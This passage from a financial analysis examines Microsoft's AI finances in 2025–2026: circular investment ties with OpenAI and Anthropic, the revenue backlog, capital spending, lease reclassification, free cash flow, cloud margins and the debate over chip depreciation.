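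Microsoft and OpenAI extended their partnership again in April 2026. Microsoft still receives revenue-sharing payments and has the right to build OpenAI's models into its own products. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) described the relationship as less exclusive than before, though the financial ties remain close.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to spend $30 billion on Azure, less than OpenAI has promised. At the same time, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Microsoft is also a customer of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it offers through Foundry and uses in Copilot.

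### How circular financing works

These arrangements are the main reason people doubt Microsoft's AI revenue. A simplified case with invented numbers shows the mechanism:

1. Microsoft pays an AI developer $1 billion for new shares. Because this is an investment, it does not reduce Microsoft's operating income.
2. The developer spends the $1 billion on Azure.
3. Microsoft records $1 billion of revenue. If the electricity and equipment cost $600 million, it also records $400 million of profit.
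4. Microsoft has its $1 billion back, has spent $600 million on providing the service, and owns the shares.

Microsoft has in effect traded $600 million of computing for part of the developer. Its accounts show new revenue and a profit, although no money has come in from outside. This was an excellent trade if the shares turn out to be worth $2 billion, but if they become worthless, Microsoft has lost $600 million and never really made the profit it reported.

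The circle can also pass through several companies. Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic rents machines from Microsoft, and Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips to put in them. Each company can report higher sales, which make it easier for all of them to raise money. But if investors stop funding Anthropic, it rents less computing power, Microsoft needs fewer chips, and the sales that supported the companies' share prices fall.

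Newsquawk applied this objection to Microsoft, arguing that "part of the reported AI revenue is financed by the seller itself". This is true, but Microsoft's investments can explain only part of the revenue. Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion since 2019, and it earned twice that from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 alone. Even if OpenAI had saved all of Microsoft's money and spent it on Azure that year, it would have covered only half the total. In fact, OpenAI had spent much of it long before, and Microsoft had only $1.1 billion left to pay. Microsoft's maximum investment in Anthropic is a sixth of what Anthropic promised to spend on Azure, or half if Nvidia's investment is included.

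So Microsoft is not simply buying its own services. But an AI developer that spends more than it earns still has to pay its bills with investors' money. The risk is much the same whether those investors are suppliers, banks or pension funds, because any of them could stop investing.

### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft has repeatedly described its backlog as broad. In October 2025, when an analyst asked how concentrated it was, Hood replied that it "covers customers of all sizes", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. The backlog was then $392 billion and did not yet include OpenAI's $250 billion commitment. Three months later, with that commitment included, OpenAI accounted for almost half of the backlog.

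In July 2026 Microsoft said that customers other than the frontier model companies accounted for the whole $51 billion increase since March. Excluding OpenAI, new bookings grew 18%, up from 7% in the previous quarter.

The bookings figure is the better of the two because it compares the same season in two years. The backlog normally rises sharply in the last quarter of Microsoft's fiscal year, when the company signs an unusually large number of multi-year contracts. The $51 billion increase is close to the rise of about $53 billion in the spring of 2025, which started from a backlog of about $315 billion in March, based on Microsoft's April figures.

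The frontier companies had signed enormous contracts half a year earlier and were now using them up, so it is unsurprising that they added nothing to the backlog in those three months. Microsoft's statement is good evidence that its ordinary business was growing, but about $250 billion still depended on OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay

OpenAI's commitment looks less extreme compared with its current spending. At the July to September 2026 pace, Microsoft would earn $40 billion a year from OpenAI, and a commitment of $250 billion to $270 billion would last between six and seven years. Some of the $40 billion is revenue sharing, so OpenAI is using up its commitment more slowly than this. But the contract may well require OpenAI to spend faster, because so much of Microsoft's backlog is due within a few years.

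There is no clear sign that OpenAI is paying late. It owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June and $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), which relied on TechCrunch's account of the quarterly filing. The September debt equals about 66 days of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. Microsoft generally requires payment within 30 to 60 days, but some of the debt would have been for services it had not yet invoiced.

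OpenAI's earnings and losses are harder to establish from Microsoft's accounts. For July to September 2025, Microsoft recorded a pre-tax charge of $4.1 billion, mainly for its share of OpenAI's losses. Since Microsoft owned no more than about a third of the company, OpenAI's total loss for those three months was probably $12 billion or more. Accounting losses can include items that use no cash, so OpenAI may have spent less than that, but it was still relying heavily on investors.

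The October 2025 agreement removed this clue. Microsoft now records its share of the change in OpenAI's net assets, which rise when OpenAI sells new shares. Microsoft can therefore report a gain on its stake in a quarter when OpenAI's business loses money, and the gain does not show that OpenAI can cover its expenses from sales.

Anthropic disclosed much more in a securities filing in November 2026. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that it had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the previous quarter. The company blamed the operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

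Anthropic had about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 times its annual revenue of $68 billion at the latest pace. Spread over ten years (an invented period, for illustration), they would cost about $90 billion a year, so Anthropic needs to keep growing to meet them. Its quarterly growth had already slowed from about 144% to 47%. The $30 billion Azure commitment looks affordable on its own because it equals less than six months of Anthropic's sales, and an operating loss of about 3% of revenue is small for a company growing so fast.

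OpenAI and Anthropic also compete for some of the same customers. Both could succeed if the market grows enough, but Microsoft cannot assume that one would keep paying if the other failed, because a general fall in the price of AI services would hurt both.

Microsoft's shortage of capacity gives it some protection against losing a customer. If OpenAI had cancelled part of its contract in the summer of 2026, Azure could have rented many of the machines to other customers who were already waiting. But OpenAI is most likely to default after demand for AI has disappointed, when fewer customers would be waiting and they would probably pay less. The contracts with frontier companies therefore matter more to the bubble question than their share of current revenue suggests.

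### The flat backlog of October 2026

In October Microsoft reported a backlog of $677 billion, $1 billion less than in July. It was still 73% higher than a year earlier, but only because the September 2025 figure did not yet include the largest OpenAI contract. From the end of 2026, both years' figures will include that contract, so the growth rate will fall sharply even if nothing else changes.

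Customers kept signing contracts while the backlog stayed flat. Microsoft expected to earn about $203 billion from its June backlog over twelve months, or roughly $51 billion a quarter, so customers had to make about $50 billion of new commitments between July and September to keep the total almost level. The same calculation for those months in 2025 gives about $61 billion. This suggests that new bookings fell, but the calculation is too rough to give a growth rate because it leaves out contracts that customers sign and use within one quarter and assumes that Microsoft earns the money evenly over the year.

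Much of that fall probably comes from the comparison with the earlier quarter, when OpenAI's Azure commitments more than doubled bookings. Hood warned in July that those contracts would make the growth rates volatile. OpenAI also used as much as $10 billion of its commitment between July and September 2026. Unless OpenAI signed a new commitment, the backlog from all other customers rose by up to $9 billion.

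Azure's revenue grew 48% in the same quarter, so Microsoft was delivering computing power much faster than it was adding to its backlog of customer commitments. With $677 billion in the backlog, that can continue for a long time, but not indefinitely. Whether OpenAI signs another large renewal or expansion will affect the backlog more than thousands of ordinary contracts.

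## How much Microsoft spends on data centers and chips

Microsoft has to buy or rent machines before it can deliver the computing power in its backlog. Its capital expenditure for April to June 2026 was $41 billion, or 46% of the quarter's revenue. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026), that was 69% more than a year earlier, which implies spending of about $24 billion, or 32% of revenue, in the same quarter of 2025.

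### Three figures for one quarter

On its July earnings call, Microsoft gave three figures for the same quarter's spending:

| Figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $41 billion | Buildings and equipment added in the quarter, including finance leases that began |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $35.8 billion | Bills paid in the quarter, including some for earlier deliveries |
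| Finance leases | $5.6 billion | The value of finance leases that began in the quarter, mostly still to be paid |

Microsoft's capital expenditure of $41 billion already includes $5.6 billion of finance leases, so adding the two would count the leases twice. Microsoft bought the remaining $35.4 billion outright, and it paid $35.8 billion in cash. The $0.4 billion difference is small enough to come from rounding and the delay between delivery and payment.

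The $41 billion is a better measure of how fast Microsoft is expanding, while the $35.8 billion measures the strain on its cash. Neither figure includes operating leases.

### What the money bought

About two thirds of the $41 billion, or $27 billion, went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. The other $14 billion went on assets that last much longer, such as land and buildings. Finance leases, mostly for large data center sites, made up $5.6 billion of that.

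Chips are a riskier purchase than buildings. If demand for AI arrives two years late, an empty building can still house newer chips, but chips bought in 2026 will have used up a large part of their working lives. Microsoft's spending has shifted toward chips and other short-lived assets. In July to September 2025, Directions on Microsoft reported, about half of the $34.9 billion total, or roughly $17 billion, went on CPUs and GPUs. Three quarters later, spending on short-lived assets had risen to $27 billion, while spending on long-lived assets had fallen from roughly $17 billion to $14 billion. Part of the rise came from higher component prices, but Microsoft did not disclose how much.

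In June 2026, Microsoft had servers, network equipment and software that had cost $215.9 billion, 63% more than a year earlier, according to its annual report. Its buildings had cost $182.7 billion, up 32%. After depreciation, all its property and equipment came to $313.1 billion, up 53%, while Azure's revenue for the year grew about 40%. Some of this gap comes from the normal delay between buying equipment and earning money from it. The gap could also mean that each new dollar of equipment earns less than the last, but readers can't tell from the balance sheet alone how much of it is due to either cause.

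Microsoft added one gigawatt of capacity in the quarter. The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some of the $41 billion went to replacing old servers or to sites that will open later, and some of the new gigawatt may be in buildings that Microsoft rents under operating leases, so $41 billion is not the cost of a gigawatt.

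### Why free cash flow fell while profit rose

In the quarter, Microsoft generated $55.4 billion in cash from its operations and paid $35.8 billion for property and equipment. That left free cash flow of $19.6 billion, down from $25.6 billion a year earlier. Net income rose 31% over the same period.

The pattern is the same for the full year. The table goes from net income to free cash flow, using the cash flow statement in Microsoft's July release.

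| | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | $101.8 billion | $133.7 billion | +$31.9 billion |
| Add back depreciation and similar charges | $29.4 billion | $38.5 billion | +$9.1 billion |
| Remove gains and losses on investments | $5.3 billion | −$11.0 billion | −$16.4 billion |
| Adjust for postponed taxes | −$7.1 billion | $14.2 billion | +$21.2 billion |
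| Everything else | $6.6 billion | $7.5 billion | +$0.9 billion |
| Cash from operations | $136.2 billion | $182.9 billion | +$46.8 billion |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | −$64.6 billion | −$115.9 billion | −$51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $71.6 billion | $67.0 billion | −$4.6 billion |

Payments for property and equipment rose by $51.4 billion, or 80%, but depreciation and similar charges rose by $9.1 billion. Most of the extra spending therefore hasn't yet been deducted from profit. Net income also benefited from the investment gains, which were mostly unrealized. The change from investment losses to gains added $16.4 billion to pre-tax income, equal to about half the increase in net income.

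Postponed taxes, by contrast, raised free cash flow. Microsoft subtracts the tax it will eventually owe on the year's earnings when it calculates its profit, but it can pay some of that tax later because tax law can let a company deduct the cost of new equipment much sooner than its accounts do. Microsoft paid 26% less income tax than a year earlier, although its income before tax was 34% higher. Without the $21.2 billion swing in postponed taxes, free cash flow would have been about $46 billion. A good part of that swing came from equipment, since the tax Microsoft had postponed because of depreciation tripled in the year, from $5.7 billion to $17.7 billion. This benefit will fade once spending levels off, because a company cannot deduct the same cost again later.

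Some of the cost of expansion never appears in free cash flow. In fiscal 2026 Microsoft spent $19.9 billion on "other" investing, mostly to help buy components. In June, other companies owed it $27.8 billion related to server components, up from $8.2 billion a year earlier. Presumably Microsoft buys scarce parts and passes them to the manufacturers that assemble its servers, and the manufacturers pay for them later. Microsoft also paid off $3.1 billion of finance leases, which the cash flow statement treats like a loan repayment.

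A stricter measure of free cash flow, which subtracts both items, fell 39%, from $71.6 billion to $44.0 billion, while the usual measure fell 6%. The stricter measure is somewhat too strict because Microsoft should eventually get the component money back, but it will probably have to keep advancing more while it keeps ordering more servers.

Microsoft also still owed $26.7 billion for property and equipment in June 2026, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier, because it was slower to pay or had more recent deliveries to pay for. Paying these bills will reduce free cash flow in later quarters, though Microsoft may cover some of them with money it has already advanced for components.

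None of this puts Microsoft in financial difficulty. It spent $48.7 billion of its free cash flow on dividends and share buybacks, which it could cut if it had to. But that left $18.3 billion, less than it spent on "other" investing, which is one reason its savings shrank during the year. It had also set aside $11.3 billion of investments under an agreement with a supplier, so it can't freely spend all of its remaining savings.

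Hood expects free cash flow to stay positive in fiscal 2027. This is a weak assurance, because free cash flow was $67 billion in fiscal 2026 and could fall by nearly that much and still be positive.

### Why a longer life for buildings lowered reported spending

From July 2026, Microsoft assumes that its data centers and offices will last 25 years instead of 15. For a building that cost $1 billion, annual depreciation falls from $67 million to $40 million. The company based the change on its experience with such buildings and expected it to add very little to operating income in fiscal 2027. Twenty-five years is not an aggressive assumption for a building. (How long chips last is much more disputed, and matters more for profit.)

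The change has a larger effect on buildings that Microsoft rents. US accounting rules treat a lease as a finance lease if it meets any of several tests meant to identify rentals that are effectively purchases. One test is whether the lease covers most of the building's remaining life, which companies usually take to mean at least 75%. Another is whether the payments are worth nearly as much as the building, usually at least 90%.

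Suppose Microsoft rents a new data center worth $1 billion for 15 years, at $80 million a year. At 4.5% interest, the average rate on its finance leases, those payments are worth $859 million when the lease begins. That is 86% of the building's value, just below the 90% threshold, so the lease's classification depends on how long the building will last.

| | If the building lasts 15 years | If the building lasts 25 years |
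|---|---|---|
| Share of the building's life that the lease covers | 100% | 60% |
| Type of lease | Finance | Operating |
| Added to capital expenditure when the lease begins | $859 million | Nothing |
| Rent paid each year | $80 million | $80 million |
| Total rent | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

Microsoft's reported capital expenditure is $859 million lower, even though it gets the same building and pays the same rent. For a new building, the 75% threshold has risen from a little over 11 years to almost 19. Leases between those lengths can therefore change from finance leases to operating leases, while a 20-year lease remains a finance lease. In June 2026, Microsoft's existing finance leases had 13 years left on average, so many new leases of the usual length probably fall in this range.

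Microsoft still records what it owes on an operating lease as a liability, and the rent reduces its cash from operations. The change from finance leases to operating leases should make free cash flow look slightly worse, because the whole payment on an operating lease reduces it, while part of each finance lease payment counts as repaying a loan and stays out of free cash flow.

### How the 2026 forecast fell without a cut

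Microsoft's spending forecast for calendar 2026 fell from about $190 billion in April to about $175 billion in July. The underlying plans had not changed, so the whole $15 billion drop came from leases that Microsoft now expected to classify differently.

The size of that change suggests that Microsoft was planning to rent a lot of new space. The change applies only to leases that begin after June, so the $15 billion had to come from leases starting in the second half of 2026. Microsoft took on $24.6 billion of finance leases in fiscal 2026, an average of about $12 billion every six months.

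Microsoft has not become more cautious about AI, despite the 8% cut between the two headline figures, so the cut should not reassure anyone worried about overbuilding. The Star used the phrase "lower capex" in its headline, which is true of the reported figure but misleading about the investment behind it. SiliconANGLE more accurately called the spending "steady" and thought investors were probably relieved that Microsoft had not raised its plans as some rivals had.

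In *Microsoft*, techstock01's investment newsletter called the change an "accounting trick". That goes too far, because Microsoft announced the change and its effect on the forecast at the same time. But the newsletter was right not to count it as a saving. Later forecasts for 2026 are comparable with April's only if the $15 billion is added back to them.

### Leases and orders still to come

Capital expenditure counts what Microsoft has already received. Its annual report also lists what it has promised to pay in future:

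| Commitments in June 2026 | Due by June 2027 | Due later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | $32.4 billion | $411.1 billion | $443.5 billion |
| Purchases, mostly for data centers | $169.0 billion | $25.1 billion | $194.1 billion |
| Construction | $29.8 billion | $4.7 billion | $34.6 billion |
| Total | $231.3 billion | $440.9 billion | $672.1 billion |

The lease total includes $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier. BTW Media pointed out that not all of these leases are for data centers and that some depend on conditions in the contracts, so Microsoft may not owe the full amount. These cautions are fair, but they seem unlikely to explain an increase of more than 250% in a year.

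The $329.1 billion is the total rent over as many as 20 years, so it can't be compared directly with a year's capital expenditure. In the example above, $1.2 billion of rent was worth $859 million when the lease began. At that ratio, the leases would be worth roughly $235 billion, more than Microsoft's capital expenditure for all of 2026. Much of this may never be counted in the headline figure, because Microsoft will class more of its leases as operating leases.

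If all these leases ran for 15 years, they would eventually cost about $22 billion a year. Microsoft paid about $12 billion on its leases in fiscal 2026, and its operations brought in $182.9 billion. It could therefore pay the rent even if the buildings earned nothing, but its shareholders would lose a considerable amount of money.

Microsoft's commitments of $672 billion nearly equal its $678 billion backlog. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the backlog also includes Office subscriptions, which need far fewer servers. Microsoft expects to earn the backlog over 2.3 years on average, but its leases run for up to 20 years, so it is relying on customers to renew or on new ones to replace them.

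Some customers have signed longer contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses it, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). That is about 50% more than the $30 billion it promised in 2025. The length of the commitment is also closer to the lifespan of the chips than to that of the buildings.

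### Machines rented from other cloud companies

Microsoft is short of capacity, so it also rents machines from smaller companies that specialize in AI computing. It does not show these contracts separately in the lease note in its annual report or in its table of commitments, so it is hard to tell how much of its growth depends on them.

Such a contract is normally a finance lease if it gives Microsoft control of particular machines for most of their lives, and its value then counts as capital expenditure when the machines are delivered. If Microsoft only buys a certain amount of computing as a service, the cost is an ordinary expense and is not included in capital expenditure. In October 2026, late deliveries from outside suppliers lowered Microsoft's capital expenditure, which suggests that at least some of the contracts are finance leases.

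The headline figure therefore includes an unknown share of this rented capacity. The omission matters more for judging Microsoft than for judging whether the industry is overbuilding. The supplier has to buy the machines and will report that spending itself, but Microsoft may have to keep paying for them if its own customers leave.

### Whether Microsoft could slow down

On the July call, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein Research, asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry turned out to have built too much. Hood said chips were the largest part of the spending and had relatively short lead times, so if demand changed, "you just slow down", according to Microsoft's transcript. She said Microsoft could also delay construction or wait longer before filling a finished building with chips, and that its range of customers and its own applications gave it other uses for the capacity.

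Nadella said that "all of us" were reading a book about 1873, when a boom in American railroad building ended in a financial panic. He expected ups and downs but thought the long-term shift to AI was clear.

Hood's argument is sound for future purchases, and few companies could recover from a mistake as quickly as Microsoft. It was spending about $27 billion a quarter on short-lived assets. Halving that would save almost $14 billion and raise quarterly free cash flow from about $20 billion to $33 billion.

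Microsoft couldn't do this at once, though. The $169.0 billion of purchases due by June 2027 is close to a full year of capital expenditure. It includes take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. Microsoft may be able to cancel or resell some of its other orders, but it has probably already committed to most of its spending for the following year.

Even if Microsoft slowed its spending, it would still own the servers it had already bought and owe rent on the buildings it had leased, including any it left empty. The company can stop before a mistake gets much larger, but stopping doesn't make the existing investment profitable.

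### The forecast for September and what happened

In July, Microsoft forecast capital expenditure of more than $50 billion for July to September 2026, but it spent $45.2 billion. The forecast already allowed for the new treatment of leases, so accounting does not explain the shortfall. Herrera reported that Hood attributed the shortfall to other companies delivering capacity late.

Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast for calendar 2026 again, from $175 billion to about $170 billion. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported that some contracts for GPU capacity had slipped to the first half of 2027 (*部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*, 2026). The $5 billion cut is about the same size as the quarter's shortfall, which fits that explanation. The site also reported that Microsoft expected its spending to grow faster in the first half of 2027, as the late capacity arrived.

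IREN, which rents AI computing power to Microsoft, also postponed to 2027 its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue from that business, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). The article cites reports from Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. If the review led Microsoft to drop some of them, part of the delay could become a cut.

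Misses of this size are normal. Directions on Microsoft reported that a year earlier, the company had forecast $30 billion for the same quarter and spent $34.9 billion. If a large delivery of machines arrives a few weeks early or late, its cost can move into a different quarter, so a $5 billion difference is weak evidence of a change in plans.

Between April and October, Microsoft's forecast for 2026 fell by $20 billion, or 11%. The new treatment of leases accounted for $15 billion and late deliveries for $5 billion. Microsoft did not attribute any of the drop to a decision to build less.

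The Irish Times' *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) listed the company's cash flow and cloud growth among the reasons for relief about AI spending in October. But the late deliveries probably did little for free cash flow. If the delayed contracts are finance leases, they would have required little cash at the start, so the delay lowered capital expenditure much more than it helped cash flow.

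Capital expenditure in the September quarter was 30% higher than a year earlier, compared with a 69% increase in the June quarter. But the year-earlier figure includes leases that Microsoft might now leave out. Microsoft has not said how much of the $15 billion belonged to July to September. If half did, spending under the old rules would have been about $53 billion, up about 50%. Microsoft again forecast more than $50 billion for October to December.

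## Whether the profits hold up after the cost of the equipment

Microsoft's net income of $35.8 billion for April to June 2026 includes investment gains that did not come from customers, and does not yet reflect most of the cost of its newest machines. Both make AI look more profitable than it may turn out to be.

### Gains on OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft publishes an adjusted profit figure that leaves out its stake in OpenAI, and on that basis net income rose 22% instead of 31%. The adjusted figure still includes the $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic, which added 33 cents a share, Axios reported. Subtracting that from the adjusted $4.74 leaves $4.41 a share, up 14% from $3.86 a year earlier. (The $4.47 in the first section is slightly higher because it also leaves out one-off costs, such as severance pay and write-downs at Xbox.)

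| Measure, April–June 2026 | Amount | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | $35.8 billion | 31% |
| Net income without OpenAI | $35.3 billion | 22% |
| Operating income | $40.6 billion | 18% |
| Profit per share without OpenAI or Anthropic | $4.41 | 14% |

Operating income is the best of these measures for judging AI spending, because it leaves out investment gains and taxes. Microsoft's tax rate rose from 16.5% to 18.8%, which is one reason profit per share excluding the two stakes grew more slowly than operating income.

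Operating income leaves out the interest on finance leases, which is a cost of renting data centers. That interest came to $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026, up from $1.4 billion. It equals less than 2% of operating income, so subtracting it would not yet reduce profits much.

In its annual report, Microsoft attributed most of the year's $6.5 billion pre-tax gain on OpenAI to that company's reorganization in October 2025, which reduced Microsoft's percentage of the company. A smaller percentage can produce a gain if the company has become richer. If Microsoft owned 30% of a company with net assets of $10 billion, its share would be $3 billion. If new investors then put in $30 billion and Microsoft's stake fell to 25%, its share would be a quarter of $40 billion, or $10 billion. Microsoft would record a gain of $7 billion without receiving any money. (These numbers are invented, and Microsoft's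 actual method also takes account of its special rights as an investor.)

Microsoft recorded a $4.8 billion loss on OpenAI in fiscal 2025 and a gain in fiscal 2026. After tax, that change added $8.6 billion to net income, more than a quarter of the year's increase.

Microsoft's net income rose 32% in July to September 2026, or 18% without OpenAI, according to its October release. Nearly all the difference came from a $3.1 billion loss on OpenAI a year earlier, which made the starting point unusually low. OpenAI contributed a gain of only $0.2 billion in the 2026 quarter. Operating income rose 21%, to $45.9 billion.

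Some news reports confused revenue with profit. Huamani wrote that Microsoft "earned $90 billion, or $4.81 per share". The $4.81 was profit per share, but the $90 billion was revenue, which comes to about $12 for each of Microsoft's 7.4 billion shares. A reader who took the $90 billion as profit would have thought Microsoft made two and a half times its actual profit.

Microsoft's reported profit of $4.81 a share included the effect of its OpenAI stake, and was 7 cents lower without it. Axios reversed this, writing that profit would have been 7 cents a share lower with the stake included.

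### Why the cloud's gross margin fell

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a product. For cloud services, that cost includes electricity, data center staff and depreciation on the servers. Microsoft's *Investor Metrics* gives Microsoft Cloud's gross margin as 68% for April to June 2025, then 68%, 67%, 66% and 65% for the next four quarters.

Microsoft Cloud's gross profit grew from about $31.8 billion to $38.5 billion, while its revenue rose by $12.6 billion. About 54 cents of each additional dollar of revenue therefore remained after direct costs, compared with an average of 68 cents per dollar a year earlier.

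Hood attributed the decline to Azure making up more of sales, Microsoft investing in AI infrastructure, and customers using its AI products more. Greater efficiency partly offset these effects.

The shift toward Azure can lower the average margin even if no product becomes less profitable. Azure's share of Microsoft Cloud revenue rose from 44% to 50% in the year. Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's margin, but if the rest of Microsoft Cloud had a gross margin of 82% in both quarters, the fiscal 2026 figure for the segment that contains Office, Azure's was roughly 50% in the earlier quarter and 48% in the later one. On these estimates, the shift toward Azure accounts for a little over half of the three-point fall, and lower margins within Azure for the rest. Rounding alone could move each estimate of Azure's margin by a point.

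Azure's own margin may have improved since then. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, puts Microsoft Cloud's gross margin for July to September at 66%, one point higher than in June. It also mentions better margins on Azure's products. Microsoft expected Microsoft Cloud's margin to fall back to about 65% in the following quarter because Azure's share of sales would rise again.

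Microsoft is also trying to run its AI products more cheaply. In July, it reported that its own models had cut GPU costs, by 89% for a voice model in Dynamics 365 and by up to 84% for an image model in PowerPoint. These are probably among the best cases, since Microsoft chose which ones to report.

### Why the operating margin held at 45%

Microsoft's operating margin, which is operating income divided by revenue, held steady because overhead grew more slowly than sales. The company's gross margin fell from 68.6% to 67.2% in the June quarter, but spending on research, marketing and administration fell from 23.7% of revenue to 22.1%, which slightly more than offset the decline.

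The same thing has happened on a larger scale in Intelligent Cloud, the segment that contained Azure:

| Year to June | Revenue | Gross margin | Overhead as a share of revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $87.5 billion | 66% | 23% | 43% |
| 2025 | $106.3 billion | 62% | 20% | 42% |
| 2026 | $137.8 billion | 58% | 17% | 41% |

The segment's gross margin fell eight points in two years as its delivery costs nearly doubled, but its operating margin fell only two points because overhead grew just 14%.

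Microsoft's total overhead can't keep shrinking as a share of revenue indefinitely. In the June quarter, it rose 10% while revenue rose 18%, and the number of employees fell 2%. If revenue growth also slowed to 10%, overhead's share would stop shrinking, and any further fall in gross margin would reduce the operating margin by the same amount. Even so, Microsoft expected its operating margin to fall by less than one percentage point in fiscal 2027.

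From July to September, Microsoft's operating margin was 50%, slightly higher than a year earlier. Overhead grew only 6%. AlphaSense also gives an operating margin of 53% for Microsoft Cloud, but that figure must be for the broader Agents and Infra segment, because otherwise the segments' profits don't add up to the company's total.

Intelligent Cloud's margins do not measure Azure's profitability alone, because the segment also sold software licences, which cost little to deliver. Microsoft divides some shared AI costs, including the cost of training models, among its segments according to their gross profit. About half of a shared cost would therefore go to the Office segment, so Intelligent Cloud's results include only part of what Microsoft spends on AI. Outsiders also cannot work out each segment's depreciation, because Microsoft considers it impracticable to separate.

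Company-wide depreciation more than doubled in two years, from $15.2 billion in fiscal 2024 to $22.0 billion in fiscal 2025 and $34.3 billion in fiscal 2026. Operating income grew 21% in fiscal 2026, but would have grown 26% before depreciation. The expense of the equipment has started to slow profit growth, but sales have grown fast enough to cover it.

### How long Microsoft expects its chips to last

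Microsoft's annual report gives an expected life of two to six years for servers and network equipment, with no separate figure for GPUs. In July 2022, Microsoft lengthened its estimate from four years to six. The company cited better software and advances in technology, according to the filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. The change came a few months before ChatGPT was released, so the company's experience at the time was mostly with ordinary servers.

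Extending a machine's estimated useful life from four years to six cuts its annual depreciation by a third. Hudson Labs concludes that the 2022 change raised Microsoft's gross margin by two points in fiscal 2024, but the sentence it quotes describes the increase excluding the effect of that change.

Microsoft's accounts suggest that it depreciates most of its equipment over more than three years. Its servers, network equipment and software had cost $132.8 billion by June 2025. Depreciating them over three years would come to about $44 billion a year, more than the $34.3 billion in depreciation that Microsoft recorded in fiscal 2026 for all its property, including buildings and new servers. This is only a rough check, because some older equipment had probably already been fully depreciated.

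### The dispute over chip lifetimes

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the big technology companies of understating their depreciation. Nvidia brings out better chips every year or two, and Burry argued that companies should not assume longer lives for equipment with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

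Nvidia replied that its customers assumed a life of four to six years because that was how long they used the chips, and that chips released in 2020 were still heavily used and profitable. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI was developing quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

A chip that still works after six years must also earn more than it costs to run, and a new generation of chips can push down the rental price of old ones. Microsoft reported in July that its own Maia 200 chip delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its fleet. If a new machine does 30% more work for the same money, an older one has to rent for about 23% less to compete on price, ignoring electricity.

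An invented example shows how falling rents can hide a loss. A company buys a machine for $600,000 and depreciates it over six years. The machine earns $300,000 in rent in its first year and costs $60,000 a year to run. Rents then fall 30% a year.

| Year | Rent | Running costs | Depreciation | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| 2 | $210,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
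| 3 | $147,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | −$13,000 |
| 4 | $103,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | −$57,000 |
| 5 | $72,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | −$88,000 |

In the sixth year the rent would be about $50,000, less than the running costs, so the company scraps the machine and writes off the remaining $100,000. It has lost about $68,000 in all, despite reporting a total profit of $190,000 in the first two years. If rents had fallen 20% a year, the machine would have run for all six years and made about $147,000. The company would have broken even if rents had fallen about 26% a year.

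Machines are most profitable in their early years, and a fast-growing company has many new ones. At least 38% of Microsoft's server equipment, measured by cost, was less than a year old in June 2026. Its strong current profits are therefore weaker evidence that the equipment will earn back its cost than they would be if the equipment were older.

The evidence from 2025 was mixed. In June, Amazon cut its standard price for machines with Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, by 44%. Critics could cite this as proof that chips lose value quickly. But in November the chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, said that when the contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company rented them to a new customer at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave has a financial interest in making this case, because its business depends on its chips keeping their value.

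The shortage of computing power in 2026 and the high prices Anthropic paid for short-term contracts supported the companies' case. Better software also let existing machines do more work. In July, Microsoft reported a fourfold improvement for Copilot, and AlphaSense reports a further gain of more than 50% in the following quarter.

Burry's estimate of two to three years therefore looked too short for chips in use in 2026. But a shortage raises the value of old machines as well as new ones, and many of the chips Microsoft bought that year will still be on its books in 2031. If the data centers now under construction end the shortage, rents could fall sharply, and Burry's estimate would become much more plausible.

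### What shorter lives would do to profit

At the June quarter's pace of $27 billion, Microsoft would spend about $108 billion a year on chips and other short-lived assets. Depreciating one year's purchases over six years would cost $18 billion a year, compared with $36 billion a year over three years. The $18 billion difference is about 12% of fiscal 2026 operating income.

This is the effect of only one year's purchases. If Microsoft bought $108 billion of chips at the start of every year, the costs would add up:

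| Year | Depreciation over six years | Depreciation over three years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18 billion | $36 billion | $18 billion |
| 2 | $36 billion | $72 billion | $36 billion |
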